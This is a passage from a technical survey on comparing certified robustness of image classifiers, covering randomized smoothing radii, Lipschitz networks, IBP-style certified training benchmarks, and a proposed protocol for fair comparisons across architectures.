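They first prove that a trivial classifier can achieve an arbitrarily high score. If it always answers with the most common of K classes, it is right on at least 1/K of the images and gets the largest possible radius on each of them. That radius grows without limit, though very slowly, as the number of samples increases. With ten equally common classes, σ = 1 and 100,000 samples, the trivial classifier scores 0.38, less than the 0.534 of ordinary Gaussian training. Raising σ increases its score faster, because noise does not affect a classifier that ignores its input.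 At σ = 2.5 it would score 0.95, higher than any CIFAR-10 result in the paper. Comparing models only at the same σ prevents inflating the score by raising σ, but not by taking more samples.

The number of samples can also decide a ranking. Sun and colleagues compare the trivial classifier on two equally common classes with one that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. At σ = 1 the averages are:

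| Samples | Always the same class | Right on 90% of noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Beyond 200 samples the trivial classifier stays ahead, although it gets half of the images wrong.

Easy images dominate the average because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to an image's radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76. Sun and colleagues found signs that some training methods also favour easy images. Measured by the average size of their gradients, images with p above ½ had 0.45 times as much influence on the weights as harder ones under Gaussian training, and 4.28 times as much under CAT-RS, the earlier method with the highest average radius.

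To test whether attention to easy images was enough, they modified Gaussian training to discard the hardest images partway through, show the easiest ones more often and search for noise that still fools the network on those. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-110 this gave the highest average radius at all three noise levels they tested. At σ = 0.5:

| Training | Average radius | Accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.75 |
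|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% |
| Modified Gaussian | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

The method with the best average is the worst of the three at radii of 0 and 0.25. On ImageNet, a similar modification recovered 85% to 97% of the gains that earlier methods made over Gaussian training.

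The gains are still real. A classifier that certifies 23.0% of the images at a radius of 1.75 has a much stronger guarantee there than one that certifies 4.8%, and Sun and colleagues accept that the field has progressed. Discarding the hardest images was also more than a way to game the metric. On its own, at σ = 0.5, it lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points and raised certified accuracy at every radius above zero. But a single average hides the losses on other images. Sun and colleagues used one architecture per dataset in all their experiments, so their results don't show how often the average misranks architectures.

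Sun and colleagues propose reporting the best certified accuracy over all values of σ at each radius, with the number of samples and α held fixed. This removes the arbitrary choice of σ, but the resulting curve may combine several classifiers, none of which matches it at every radius.

When the number of samples varies, one proposal is to report the distribution of p over the test images, estimated with about 100,000 samples. One model is then better than another at the same σ if, for every threshold from ½ to 1, at least as many of its images have p above the threshold. The same distribution gives results for other settings without running the network again. For example, with σ = 1, 100 samples and α = 0.01, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires p of about 0.81, which 31.6% of the test images reach with the model from the same paper. Often neither of two models is better at every threshold.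 Gaussian training does better for p between ½ and about 0.65, and other methods do better above that.

### Tighter radii and noise that varies with the input

The usual procedure treats all votes against A as votes for one rival. If A gets 45% of the votes and no other class gets more than 10%, the procedure abstains, although A is far ahead. Cohen and colleagues' full theorem uses the runner-up's probability q as well:

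radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

If the top two classes are known to have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.10, the radius is 0.58σ. When the probabilities are estimated from samples, a valid bound has to allow for error in every class, which shrinks the radius considerably with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) reduces that loss by merging the rare classes, which usually leaves three to five groups. The method still uses only votes, not the weights. It can change a ranking because it helps a model whose wrong answers are scattered over many classes more than one that keeps confusing the same two.

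Their other improvement does make the radius depend on the architecture. If the base classifier's scores cannot change quickly, A's share of the votes cannot fall as fast as in the worst case, and the radius can be larger. Proving this requires an upper bound on the classifier's Lipschitz constant. For networks trained with noise of 0.5, the product of the layer bounds was 6 for LiResNet, the residual design built for Lipschitz certificates, and about 10 billion for ResNet-110. The steepest slopes a search found near the inputs were 4.8 and 19, respectively. Using the product bound could increase LiResNet's radius but would barely change ResNet-110's, even if their votes were identical. Delattre and colleagues used the searched slopes in their experiments. A search can miss steeper slopes, so they present the results as approximations, not guarantees. The benefit is also smaller when σ is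 large or the vote is nearly unanimous.

A different line of work lets σ vary between inputs. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the certificate stays valid if σ is constant within the certified ball. They use one smoothed classifier to choose σ from 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 and another to classify the image with that σ. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and each part gets half of the allowed failure probability. With 10,000 samples and the same pretrained classifier throughout, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was:

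| Noise | Accuracy | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.61% | 57.02% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.49% | 49.46% | 28.58% | 11.22% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 47.98% | 32.17% | 19.34% | 10.30% | 4.89% |
| Chosen per image | 68.34% | 41.28% | 19.85% | 7.62% | 3.54% |

Choosing σ per image is never the best option in this table, but it is the only one with both reasonable accuracy and some images certified at a radius of 2. Adapting the classifier to the chosen noise levels raised certified accuracy to 45.27% at a radius of 0.5 and to 6.65% at a radius of 2.

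Varying σ by image lets researchers compare models without picking one σ for all images, but it adds another network that affects the result. A model with variable noise may beat one with fixed noise because its σ suits each image better, even if its classifier is no better. Variable noise also takes longer, at 22.58 seconds per image against 14.07 for ordinary smoothing on the same graphics card.

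### Ranking smoothed radii against deterministic ones

A Lipschitz radius of 0.5 is certain if the software is sound, but a smoothed radius of 0.5 may be too large with probability up to α. For 500 images at α = 0.001, the chance that at least one radius is too large could be as high as 50%. Setting α to 0.000002 gives 99.9% confidence in all 500 radii at once and lowers the cap only from 3.81σ to 3.65σ. A reader needs to know whether a paper's stated confidence applies to each radius or to all of them together.

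The methods differ far more in how much computation they need. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify ImageNet's 50,000 test images, with 100,000 samples each, at over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Horváth and colleagues cut the number of samples by a factor of up to 55 by fixing the radius of interest in advance and stopping early on clear cases. Ordinary predictions also need repeated runs. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies per prediction and on 1% with 10,000. A Lipschitz network computes both the prediction and the radius in one pass.

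The norms often differ too. Gaussian noise gives l2 radii, while most work on interval bounds reports l-infinity radii. An l2 certificate also guarantees an l-infinity radius if its l2 ball contains the l-infinity ball. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, an l-infinity radius of 2/255 requires an l2 radius of 0.43, and 8/255 requires 1.74. Sun and colleagues' modified training certifies 59.3% of images at an l2 radius of 0.5 and 23.0% at 1.75, so it certifies at least those shares at 2/255 and 8/255. The standard CNN7 networks in the 2026 verification competition reached 66.04% and 35.49%. Their l-infinity guarantees are stronger, but that doesn't show they are more robust, because the l2 balls contain far more than the l-infinity balls inside them. Converting in the other direction would be just as unfair, since an l-infinity radius of 8/255 guarantees an l2 radius of only 0.03.

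Comparing two methods in the same norm and on the same architecture still does not isolate the effect of the certificate. Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with an earlier deterministic method on the same small residual network, in l2 distance. Smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii. They attribute this to the training required by the deterministic method, which sets many of the weights to zero. The two methods therefore differ in training as well as in certificate. The smoothed classifier is also a different function from the network inside it.

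On ImageNet at an l2 radius of 1, the largest LipNeXt, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, certifies 22.4% of images. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ResNet-50 reached about 37% in 2019, and a smoothed classifier in Sun, Mao and Vechev's tests reached 52.4%. That classifier runs a denoiser and an image classifier, with 857 million parameters in total, on 10,000 noisy copies of each image. Anyone who has the compute for this and accepts a small failure probability can certify more images with smoothing. If an attack at the same radius and on the same images brings LipNeXt's accuracy below 52.4%, the smoothed classifier is also the more robust of the two, at the stated confidence.

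## How published comparisons handle architecture and what a fair one reports

Researchers who compare certified defences usually either train every method on the same network or list each method's best published network. Using the same network rules out architecture as the cause of a difference, but the result may hold only for that network. If they list the best published networks instead, readers can see which complete system has the strongest guarantee, but not whether the guarantee comes from the architecture, the training or the certificate.

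### One network for every method

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) ran six certified training methods in one code base, all on the CNN7 architecture, and checked the results with one complete verifier. Earlier papers had often copied results for other methods from older publications, which used different verifiers and time limits, and had tuned their settings too little. Some public implementations also mishandled batch normalisation, a layer that rescales a network's values using statistics from the current batch of images.

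Once every method had the same treatment, much of the advantage of the newer ones over plain IBP training disappeared at large radii. On MNIST at 0.3, the best newer method led IBP by 0.52 points of certified accuracy in the original papers and by 0.15 points in CTBench. The CIFAR-10 results were:

| Training | 2/255: certified | 2/255: attacked | 8/255: certified | 8/255: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
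| IBP | 55.99% | 56.10% | 35.28% | 35.48% |
| CROWN-IBP | 57.11% | 57.28% | 32.59% | 32.77% |
| TAPS | 61.27% | 62.62% | 35.25% | 35.69% |
| SABR | 63.61% | 65.56% | 35.34% | 36.11% |
| STAPS | 64.21% | 66.09% | 35.11% | 35.54% |
| MTL-IBP | 64.41% | 67.69% | 35.41% | 36.02% |

TAPS passes intervals through the first part of the network and runs an attack on the rest. STAPS combines this with SABR's small boxes.

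At 2/255, the ordering rule ranks 12 of the 15 pairs of networks. It cannot rank SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP against each other, because the highest certified accuracy of the three, 64.41%, is below their lowest accuracy under attack, 65.56%. At 8/255, it ranks only the five pairs that include CROWN-IBP's network, which comes last in each. The evidence doesn't support the ranking of the other five methods that the certified column at 8/255 suggests.

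The networks also tend to fail on the same images. On MNIST at 0.3, all six methods certified 9,180 of the 10,000 test images, and no method certified another 452. If the failures had been independent, about 6,816 images would have passed all six and almost none would have failed all six. The methods differ only on the remaining 368 images, so a table showing which images each network passed would be more informative than six totals that differ by a few tenths of a point.

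CNN7 is not a neutral choice. Mao, Balauca and Vechev adopted it because a 2021 paper on faster IBP training had found it best in every setting it tested, and later methods were developed on it. All six methods use intervals during training, so the choice doesn't obviously favour one of them, but it could easily put other methods at a disadvantage. For instance, IBP-R led SABR on a four-layer network but trailed it on CNN7.

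Some evidence suggests that the choice of architecture also biases comparisons within the IBP family. In the five-network comparison by Kaulen and colleagues, the standard CNN7 supplied most of the best trade-offs for SABR but only one for plain IBP training, which did better on the wide version. A benchmark restricted to the standard CNN7 therefore probably favours SABR slightly over IBP. CTBench also includes a smaller network, CNN5, but only to compare its code with another implementation, using settings tuned on CNN7.

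### Different networks in one table

Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, compared more than 20 verification and training approaches. They ran the deterministic verifiers on a shared set of trained networks of different sizes. For randomized smoothing, they compared the best results that training and certificate achieved together. They kept the two groups separate because their guarantees mean different things and apply to different kinds of model.

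On larger networks, linear relaxation usually did best, while complete verifiers were too slow and most other methods certified almost nothing. On networks trained with CROWN-IBP, IBP and CROWN certified many images and the other verifiers failed. Li and colleagues conclude that a robustly trained model often scores poorly with a verifier that doesn't match its training. For example, a network trained for smoothing may have many unstable neurons. Running one verifier on many networks is a good way to study the verifier, but it can be a very uneven test of the networks.

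The same benchmark has a leaderboard that lists the five highest certified accuracies in each setting, each with its own training and verification. This avoids the mismatch but lets everything vary at once. Tables of Lipschitz networks, such as the one for LipNeXt, usually add parameter counts. A reader can then rule out size as the reason when a smaller network does better, but can't tell from the count alone how much of a larger network's lead came from size. Parameter counts also omit the computation needed to run the model, which for a smoothed classifier includes thousands of passes per image.

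Much can change between the rows of a comparison table. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) fits a Gaussian to each class in the output of a pretrained image encoder, then computes a radius from these Gaussians and the encoder's local Lipschitz constant. On CIFAR-10 it reports 78.2% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5, against 60.2% for the best smoothed models it takes from the SoK leaderboard.

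The encoder is a fine-tuned variant of CLIP, a model trained on images and text, so its pretraining may explain part of the lead. A more serious problem is that Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constant with CLEVER, which doesn't prove a bound, so the radii may be too large. Their 78.2% is an estimate, while the 60.2% is a guarantee with a stated confidence level. An estimate can't serve as a lower limit in the ordering rule, so the table doesn't establish which model has the stronger guarantee.

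### Comparing whole trade-offs

Even on the same network, results depend on how much ordinary accuracy each researcher gave up for certified accuracy. Certified training methods have settings that control this trade-off, and papers usually report only one choice of settings. Kaulen and colleagues object that researchers make this choice with different goals. CTBench tuned for certified accuracy alone, De Palma and colleagues had used the sum of ordinary and certified accuracy, and most other papers do not disclose their goal. Two methods with identical trade-offs could therefore look different because their developers chose different settings.

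Their alternative is to compare Pareto fronts, which contain all the best trade-offs found for each method. They search for a front as follows:

1. Define a wide range for every setting, including the learning rate, the optimiser, the length of each training phase, the training radius and the method's own parameters.
2. Train 100 configurations in each of three independent runs. A statistical model of the results so far proposes the next configuration, aiming to extend the front.
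3. Estimate certified accuracy with cheap incomplete verifiers, and steer the search away from useless extremes. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a configuration needs at least 60% ordinary and 40% certified accuracy.
4. Merge the three fronts. If more than five configurations remain, group those with nearly equal results and keep one from each group. Then run α,β-CROWN on the survivors for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

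This table gives certified accuracy on CNN7 from the original papers, from CTBench and from the new search. The last column contains the highest value that Kaulen and colleagues list for each method:

| Setting | Training | Original | CTBench | New search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 63.24% | 64.41% | 64.54% |
| | SABR | 62.84% | 63.61% | 64.44% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 53.97% | 57.11% | 60.94% |
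| | IBP | 52.85% | 55.99% | 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.44% | 35.41% | 35.27% |
| | SABR | 35.13% | 35.34% | 34.96% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 33.38% | 32.59% | 34.41% |
| | IBP | 34.97% | 35.28% | 35.35% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 26.09% | 27.73% | 30.67% |
| | SABR | 20.46% | 20.96% | 28.86% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 17.93% | 22.14% | 22.20% |
| | IBP | 17.87% | 19.82% | 21.60% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | MTL-IBP | 93.62% | 93.90% | 93.73% |
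| | SABR | 93.40% | 93.68% | 93.55% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 92.98% | 93.90% | 93.25% |
| | IBP | 93.10% | 93.80% | 94.00% |

Comparing four methods in each of four settings gives 24 pairs, and the order changed in four of them between the original papers and the new search. In each case IBP, the oldest method, overtook SABR or MTL-IBP at one of the two large radii. All of IBP's new leads are under half a point. Kaulen and colleagues treat half a point as the smallest meaningful difference because retraining with other random seeds changed the results by up to that much. It would be more accurate to call these pairs ties. Three of the four original leads were also no bigger than half a point.

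The largest reversal appears only when CTBench is included. On TinyImageNet, SABR was 2.5 points ahead of CROWN-IBP in the original papers, 1.2 points behind it in CTBench and 6.7 points ahead in the new search. All three comparisons used a version of CNN7. Kaulen and colleagues retrained published configurations in their own code and got results similar to the published ones, so the new settings account for most of the new search's gains. If tuning can change the gap between two methods by almost eight points on one type of network, a gap of two or three points between methods on different networks is weak evidence about either the methods or the architectures.

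The fronts show trade-offs that the highest certified accuracies leave out, and a single ranking would be wrong for some users in all three settings. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, only SABR and MTL-IBP contribute to the combined front. SABR is better for users who want high ordinary accuracy, and MTL-IBP for those who want the most certified images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all four methods contribute.

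The fast verification in step 3 is a weakness of the search. For IBP at 8/255, it ranked the final configurations in the same order as complete verification did. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.33, though this is based on ten networks. The search may therefore have discarded good MTL-IBP networks whose robustness only a complete verifier could prove. The loose certificate could affect the comparison in this way even though it doesn't produce the final figures.

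### Three accuracies for each model

Two 2026 papers on distillation report ordinary accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack and certified accuracy for the same models. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, starts from CC-IBP, a method that mixes the margins found by an attack with IBP's bounds on them. CC-Dist adds a penalty that pulls the network's last hidden layer towards that of an adversarially trained teacher. Melis and colleagues compared CC-Dist in a common set-up with AD-CERT, their own method, which copies the teacher's outputs instead. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with CNN7 throughout, the results were:

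| Experiment | Training | Accuracy | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma | CC-IBP | 79.83% | 69.03% | 63.51% |
| De Palma | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| Melis and colleagues | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% |
| Melis and colleagues | CC-Dist | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% |

In De Palma's experiment, distillation raises all three figures. Each is an average over six training runs, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. If distillation had only made the network easier to verify, certified accuracy should have risen without the other two. The ordering rule doesn't prove the gain in robustness, because 64.43% is below 69.03%, but the rise in all three figures makes it likely. At 8/255, only the gain in ordinary accuracy was clear.

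The comparison between AD-CERT and CC-Dist is less clear. AD-CERT is 5.4 points ahead in certified accuracy and 1.6 points behind under attack, so it has the better guarantee, but either network could be more robust. The certified lead is also doubtful, because CC-Dist certifies 59.80% here and 64.43% in De Palma's own experiment, although the other two accuracies nearly match. Melis and colleagues gave CC-Dist the settings they had used for AD-CERT, and they name the teacher as the main remaining difference from the original. AD-CERT's published 65.08% is only half a point above the 64.60% they quote from De Palma's paper. The comparison was therefore uneven even though both methods used the same network, code and settings, because the settings suited AD-CERT better.

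Poor tuning can also distort comparisons of accuracy under attack. Mao, Balauca and Vechev report that certified training at 8/255 gives higher accuracy under attack than ordinary PGD training, with 36.11% for SABR and 35.93% for PGD. But the PGD-trained CNN7 that De Palma used as a teacher reached 41.62% under AutoAttack.

### Whether a larger radius means more security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. A certificate guarantees that the predicted class stays the same for nearby inputs. It doesn't guarantee that the class is right, and an input that an attacker has already altered can still be certified. An attacker who can see the certificates also learns where not to search for adversarial examples. Cullen and colleagues worry that users will hear the word "guarantee" and drop other precautions.

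This argument applies only weakly to comparisons on a test set, where researchers know the correct labels and so already count misclassified images as failures. It matters more when someone uses the ranking to choose a model for deployment, where the inputs have no labels.

Cullen and colleagues also complain that papers rarely compare the computing resources needed for different kinds of certificate. These are hard to put on one scale. The many passes of smoothing can run in parallel on any number of processors, while bound propagation may need only one pass but far more memory. They point to the verification competition VNN-COMP as an example to follow, although it leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz methods. They also object to radii reported without context, because a radius of 2 around an image might contain all the other images in one dataset and no other images in another. The same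 improvement in radius can therefore matter a lot or hardly at all.

They consider the reply that any certificate improves security somewhat, even if it doesn't make a model secure. They accept this but think the false confidence could outweigh the gain. They also consider the reply that certificates are still basic research for technical readers, who don't need protecting from a misleading word. They answer that technical readers also need to know the limits, and that the results will reach non-technical readers too. Neither exchange affects whether a certified radius is correct, but a ranking of defences should state its threat model and the defences' trade-offs.

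### A protocol for comparing different architectures

The evidence supports the following procedure.

1. **State the question.** A comparison may concern the guarantees of two finished models, their true robustness, or the effect of an architecture or training method. The same figures can settle one of these questions and leave another open, as they do for AD-CERT and CC-Dist. A claim about an architecture needs the most evidence, because training and tuning have to be ruled out as well.

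2. **Report ordinary, certified and attack accuracy on the same images.** Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack enclose robust accuracy only if the images match. De Palma gives one TinyImageNet model a certified accuracy of 32.6% and an accuracy under attack of 32.3%, which would be impossible on a single set of images. The certified figure covers only the first 500. The sample must also be large enough. CTBench puts the certified accuracy of PGD-trained networks at about zero on the strength of ten images. De Palma's PGD-trained teacher for TinyImageNet certified 17.4% of 500 images, and a network with that rate would fail on ten random images about 15% of the time.

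3. **Run the strongest feasible verifier on every model, with the same time limit, and report the timeouts.** A weak verifier can reverse a ranking. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained published configurations for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and checked them with CROWN alone, IBP certified 53.21% of images, MTL-IBP 50.09% and SABR 46.29%. With complete verifiers, the original papers had put MTL-IBP and SABR about ten points ahead of IBP. The time limit can often be shorter than is customary. Cutting it from 1,000 to 100 seconds left the CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged and reduced the verification time for SABR from 1,585 to 227 hours. That test used one architecture, however, and in the 2026 verification competition a wide CNN7 timed out more than twice as often as the standard one, so a short limit is riskier when widths differ.

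4. **Add a certificate of a different kind.** If two certificates with different sources of error give the same order, looseness is a less likely explanation for it. For deterministic certificates of the same network, an image counts as certified if either method proves it, so the extra test can only narrow the uncertainty. A bad result from the second certificate proves little, because it may only be the mismatch that Li and colleagues describe. Smoothing can't provide the second opinion, because it certifies a different classifier.

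5. **Tune each method separately at several widths and depths.** Shared settings may suit one side better, as with CC-Dist. Every method should get the same number of trials, and the choice should use images outside the test set. The best configurations then need retraining with new random seeds, because a search through hundreds of networks will pick some that were merely lucky.

6. **Compare curves.** One curve plots certified against ordinary accuracy, and another plots certified accuracy against the radius. If one model's curve lies above the other's throughout, the choice of operating point doesn't matter. If the curves cross, as they do for SABR and MTL-IBP, the report should say where. Among Lipschitz networks the order also changes with the radius, which a result at 36/255 alone would miss.

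7. **Match the training data, the norm and the input scaling, and report the cost.** Extra data or pretraining can improve a model whatever its architecture. Scaling errors are easier to overlook. Many networks subtract the average pixel value and divide by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, this step multiplies every distance by four, so a radius of 0.1 measured after it is only 0.025 on the original scale.

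The full procedure requires a lot of computation. The search by Kaulen and colleagues takes 300 training runs per method in each setting, so covering five networks takes 1,500, not counting any complete verification. They concede that such demands could limit this research to groups with large computing clusters. Step 2 requires much less computation and is sometimes enough to rank two models.

### SortNet against CNN7

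SortNet is a network without ReLUs whose Lipschitz constant is 1, and it holds the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in the table by Melis and colleagues. They list its published results beside those of their own AD-CERT networks, which use CNN7. The two systems differ in architecture, training and certificate. Each row below refers to a separately trained pair of models:

| Dataset and radius | SortNet: accuracy | SortNet: certified | AD-CERT: certified | AD-CERT: under attack |
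|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.01% | 98.14% | 98.53% | 98.55% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.46% | 93.40% | 93.98% | 94.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72% | 56.94% | 65.08% | 68.39% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% | 35.84% | 36.69% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69% | 18.18% | 28.19% | 31.14% |

The table has no attack results for SortNet, so its ordinary accuracy has to serve as the upper limit on its robust accuracy.

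On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the model with the higher certified accuracy is also the more robust one. SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.39% exceeds AD-CERT's 36.69% accuracy under attack, so SortNet is more robust by at least 3.7 points on these test images, and a better verifier could not change this. SortNet also has the higher ordinary accuracy, 54.84% against 53.69%.

AD-CERT certifies 28.19% of TinyImageNet images, more than the 25.69% that SortNet classifies correctly before any attack. AD-CERT is therefore more robust on this dataset, however loose SortNet's certificate may be.

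The published figures do not prove that AD-CERT is more robust than SortNet at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, although its certified accuracy is eight points higher, because that accuracy, 65.08%, is still below SortNet's ordinary accuracy of 67.72%. An attack on SortNet would probably settle the question. It would need to succeed on only 265 of the 10,000 test images, or about 4% of those SortNet classifies correctly, and the attack on AD-CERT at the same radius succeeded on nearly 14% of those AD-CERT classifies correctly. The two MNIST rows are also undecided, with differences in certified accuracy of less than a point.

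SortNet's lead at 8/255 extends to other CNN7 networks. Its certified accuracy is higher than the accuracy under attack of all six certified training methods in CTBench, the best of which reaches 36.11%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius, but the limitation may be only in what present methods can certify about them. CTBench includes a CNN7 trained with EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training, which has 78.95% ordinary accuracy and 42.48% accuracy under attack. Its certified accuracy is about zero, so it has no useful guarantee, but it may be more robust than SortNet.
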